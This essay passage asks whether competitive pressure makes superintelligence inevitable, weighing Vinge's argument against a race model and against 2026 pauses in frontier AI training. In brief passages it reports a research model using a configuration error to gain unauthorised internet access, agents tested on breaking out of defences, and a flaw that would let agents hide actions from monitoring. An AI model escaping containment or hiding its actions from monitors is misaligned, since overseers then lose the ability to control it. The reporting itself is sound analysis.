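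Restrepo and Jones disagree less than it might seem. A task that is a weak link keeps people important only while machines can't do it. Restrepo assumes that machines can do every task, so his bottlenecks eventually stop depending on people. For a superintelligence, that assumption is reasonable for intellectual work, but physical work depends on robots, and a few jobs may depend on customers who insist on a human. Jones's argument is therefore most useful for the period before superintelligence, when people still do some of the essential work. During that period it applies to both need and contribution, because people have to invent whatever the machines can't.

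Experiments are a different sort of limit, because even a very fast mind would have to conduct them and wait for the results, as More noted. If a new drug takes eight years of thinking and two years of trials, a machine that thinks a million times faster still needs just over two years, so it develops the drug only about five times as fast. But the trials would take a human inventor just as long, so slow experiments delay the benefits of machine invention without giving human inventors anything to add.

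At first, people would still know some things better than the machine does, especially what they want. OpenAI chose every problem for its 722 mathematical manuscripts, and the model wrote the proofs. Choosing problems contributes to invention and is also a form of control. If the machine is docile, it may be the last contribution people keep making, though it doesn't require them to be good at inventing.

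### If it can happen, will it?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought the competition to automate would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He thought competition would also discourage people from building docile machines, because any rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less able than one without them.

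The argument depends on what each competitor expects to gain. Suppose two companies can each race or wait. A company that races alone gets 10, and one that waits while the other races gets 0. If both wait they get 8 each, and if both race they get 4 each. Racing is better whatever the other company does, since 10 is more than 8 and 4 is more than 0. Both therefore race, although each would gain more if both waited.

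Now suppose the companies believe that racing has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 6 on average, so a company prefers to wait if it knows that the other will wait. If it expects the other to race, it still prefers to race, because waiting would earn it nothing. Fear of disaster can therefore end the race, but only if each company can check what the other is doing. Vinge assumed that fear would make no difference, which is true in the first case but not in this one.

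In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar diagnosis in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to set the pace of automated AI development. They wanted people to have the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to stop immediately. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

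### The pauses of 2026

By August, some companies had slowed down without any such tools. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. The White House planned to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them.

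On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They said they would put safety ahead of growth even if that required sacrifices. This is evidence that competitors can agree about the danger, although endorsing a slower pace is much easier than delaying development.

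OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its defences, had teams of AI agents try to break out of them, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The pause lasted weeks at most and was meant to make further training safer.

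The July signatories had asked the US government for help, but it did not want a slower pace. In late September, CBS News and the Associated Press reported that President Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The plan to vet models is consistent with this, since a government can inspect each new model without limiting how quickly companies develop the next one.

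Anthropic's delay became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei published an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as "Part Two" of his September essay. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over rivals.

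UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, which Amodei said would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow.

Anthropic's competitors kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and thezvi reports that Google's new Gemini Neon got very positive reviews. These releases are only weak support for Vinge. Companies train models well before they release them, so the releases are weak evidence that anyone took advantage of Anthropic's delay.

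### What a temporary pause can show

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether outsiders can check Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. In its October filing for a stock market listing, it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The blog's author accepts that the date probably did move, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But a rival that wanted to wait only if Anthropic waited would have had to take the company's word for it.

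Outside reviewers can help with this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Countries that don't trust one another would need much better access than these reviewers had.

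Vinge claimed that the Singularity would happen if it could, and a delay of six weeks or even ten years is compatible with that, so a temporary pause can't refute him. The pauses do show that companies can give up some of their lead when they think the danger is serious enough. This counts against the strictest version of his argument, in which competitors take every advance as soon as it is available.

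But no company has shown that it would keep waiting while a competitor overtook it. OpenAI's pause ended quickly, and Anthropic's is due to end in January if it is satisfied with its progress on security. Neither pause reduced all AI research, and computing power that one project gives up can go to another, as most of it did when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August. A company can also race while asking for restraint. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic does both, and so encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices.

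Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation takes three months to train, the 14-day wait would lengthen each round by about 15%, and the proposed law would lengthen it by 66% to 99%. Neither wait would change how much each machine improves on the last, so a process that speeds up by itself would still speed up, but from a slower starting pace.

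On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would restrict how far and how fast machine succession goes. They would require a reliable way to measure intelligence above the human level, and would have to cover every country able to build a superintelligence.

Vinge thought the Singularity was inevitable but that people could still influence how it happened. "We are the initiators," he wrote, comparing it to an avalanche that a small push can set off. People could choose the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right push might not be clear. As Bostrom pointed out, choosing those conditions only makes sense if people can predict something about their effects. A pause that doesn't prevent superintelligence could still matter if engineers used the time to make the first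 one more docile. Good's 1965 claim was conditional on the machine being docile enough.
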